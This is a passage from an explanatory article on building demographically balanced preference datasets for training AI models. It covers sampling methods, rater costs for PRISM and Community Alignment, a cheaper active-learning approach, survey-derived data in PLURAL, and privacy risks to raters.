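| Draw a panel by quota lottery | Wrong shares | About 90% of the comparisons, in Sana and colleagues' case | Every trait with a quota |
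| Weight the raters | Wrong shares | Heavy reliance on a few people in scarce groups | Every trait with a quota |
| Offer diverse replies | Missing views | A change of prompt | None |
| Have several people judge the same replies | Flattening, if training preserves the split | Several ratings instead of one | None beyond a code for each rater |

None of these datasets changes how a developer combines the ratings. Diverse replies can make a disagreement visible in the data, but training on a pooled reward can still magnify the majority's view.

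### What it costs to ask people

PRISM paid its participants £9 an hour, which came to about £14,850 in total, or roughly 55 pence for each set of replies they rated. Community Alignment paid its raters $28 to $90 an hour. If they worked at the same pace as PRISM's participants, their pay would total about $0.4 million to $1.4 million. A large developer could easily afford that, but most university researchers couldn't.

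A cheaper option is to have a model predict most of the ratings and spend the budget on real ratings from the people it predicts worst. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, use three other models to estimate where the predictions are wrong. Their method then requests the real ratings that would help most, giving extra weight to people whose preferences the data represents poorly and to any group the developer names. With real ratings for 20% of the comparisons, it closed 75% to 86% of the gap between training on predictions alone and training on real ratings alone.

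The "real" answers in that training test were synthetic preferences of fictional people, so the saving with human raters is unknown. The method could also miss the people who need it most. If all the models are wrong in the same way about what older Muslims want, they will agree, and the method will collect few real answers from that group.

*PLURAL* (2026) uses people's answers to large international values surveys instead of recruiting new raters. A language model turns these answers into prompts with preferred and rejected replies. The sample covers 20 countries and is balanced by sex, age and education within each, so it includes many people who would never sign up to a site like Prolific. But the survey respondents never chose between chatbot replies. If someone said that religion is important, the language model has to infer which reply that person would prefer. Because it is also given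 the person's demographic profile, it could fill the gaps with stereotypes, so the researchers checked for this by hand.

### What it costs in privacy

More detailed records about raters make them easier to identify. PRISM's participants discussed abortion, their religion, disputes at work and their relationships, and the public files link these conversations to age, ethnicity, religion and country of birth. Many countries have only one participant. Anyone who knew that a friend from Malawi had taken part could probably find that friend's conversations.

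Kirk and colleagues obtained consent, replaced names with codes and checked the text for personal details. Their terms of use forbid attempts to identify anyone. Participants can still ask the researchers to remove their data, but this doesn't delete copies that others have already downloaded.

Quotas increase the risk that raters will be identified, because people with the rarest combinations of traits are the most valuable for balance and the easiest to recognise. Developers can reduce this risk by running the lottery privately and releasing only the weights, but outsiders then can't check whether the panel was balanced. Offering diverse replies avoids this trade-off because it requires no information about the raters.
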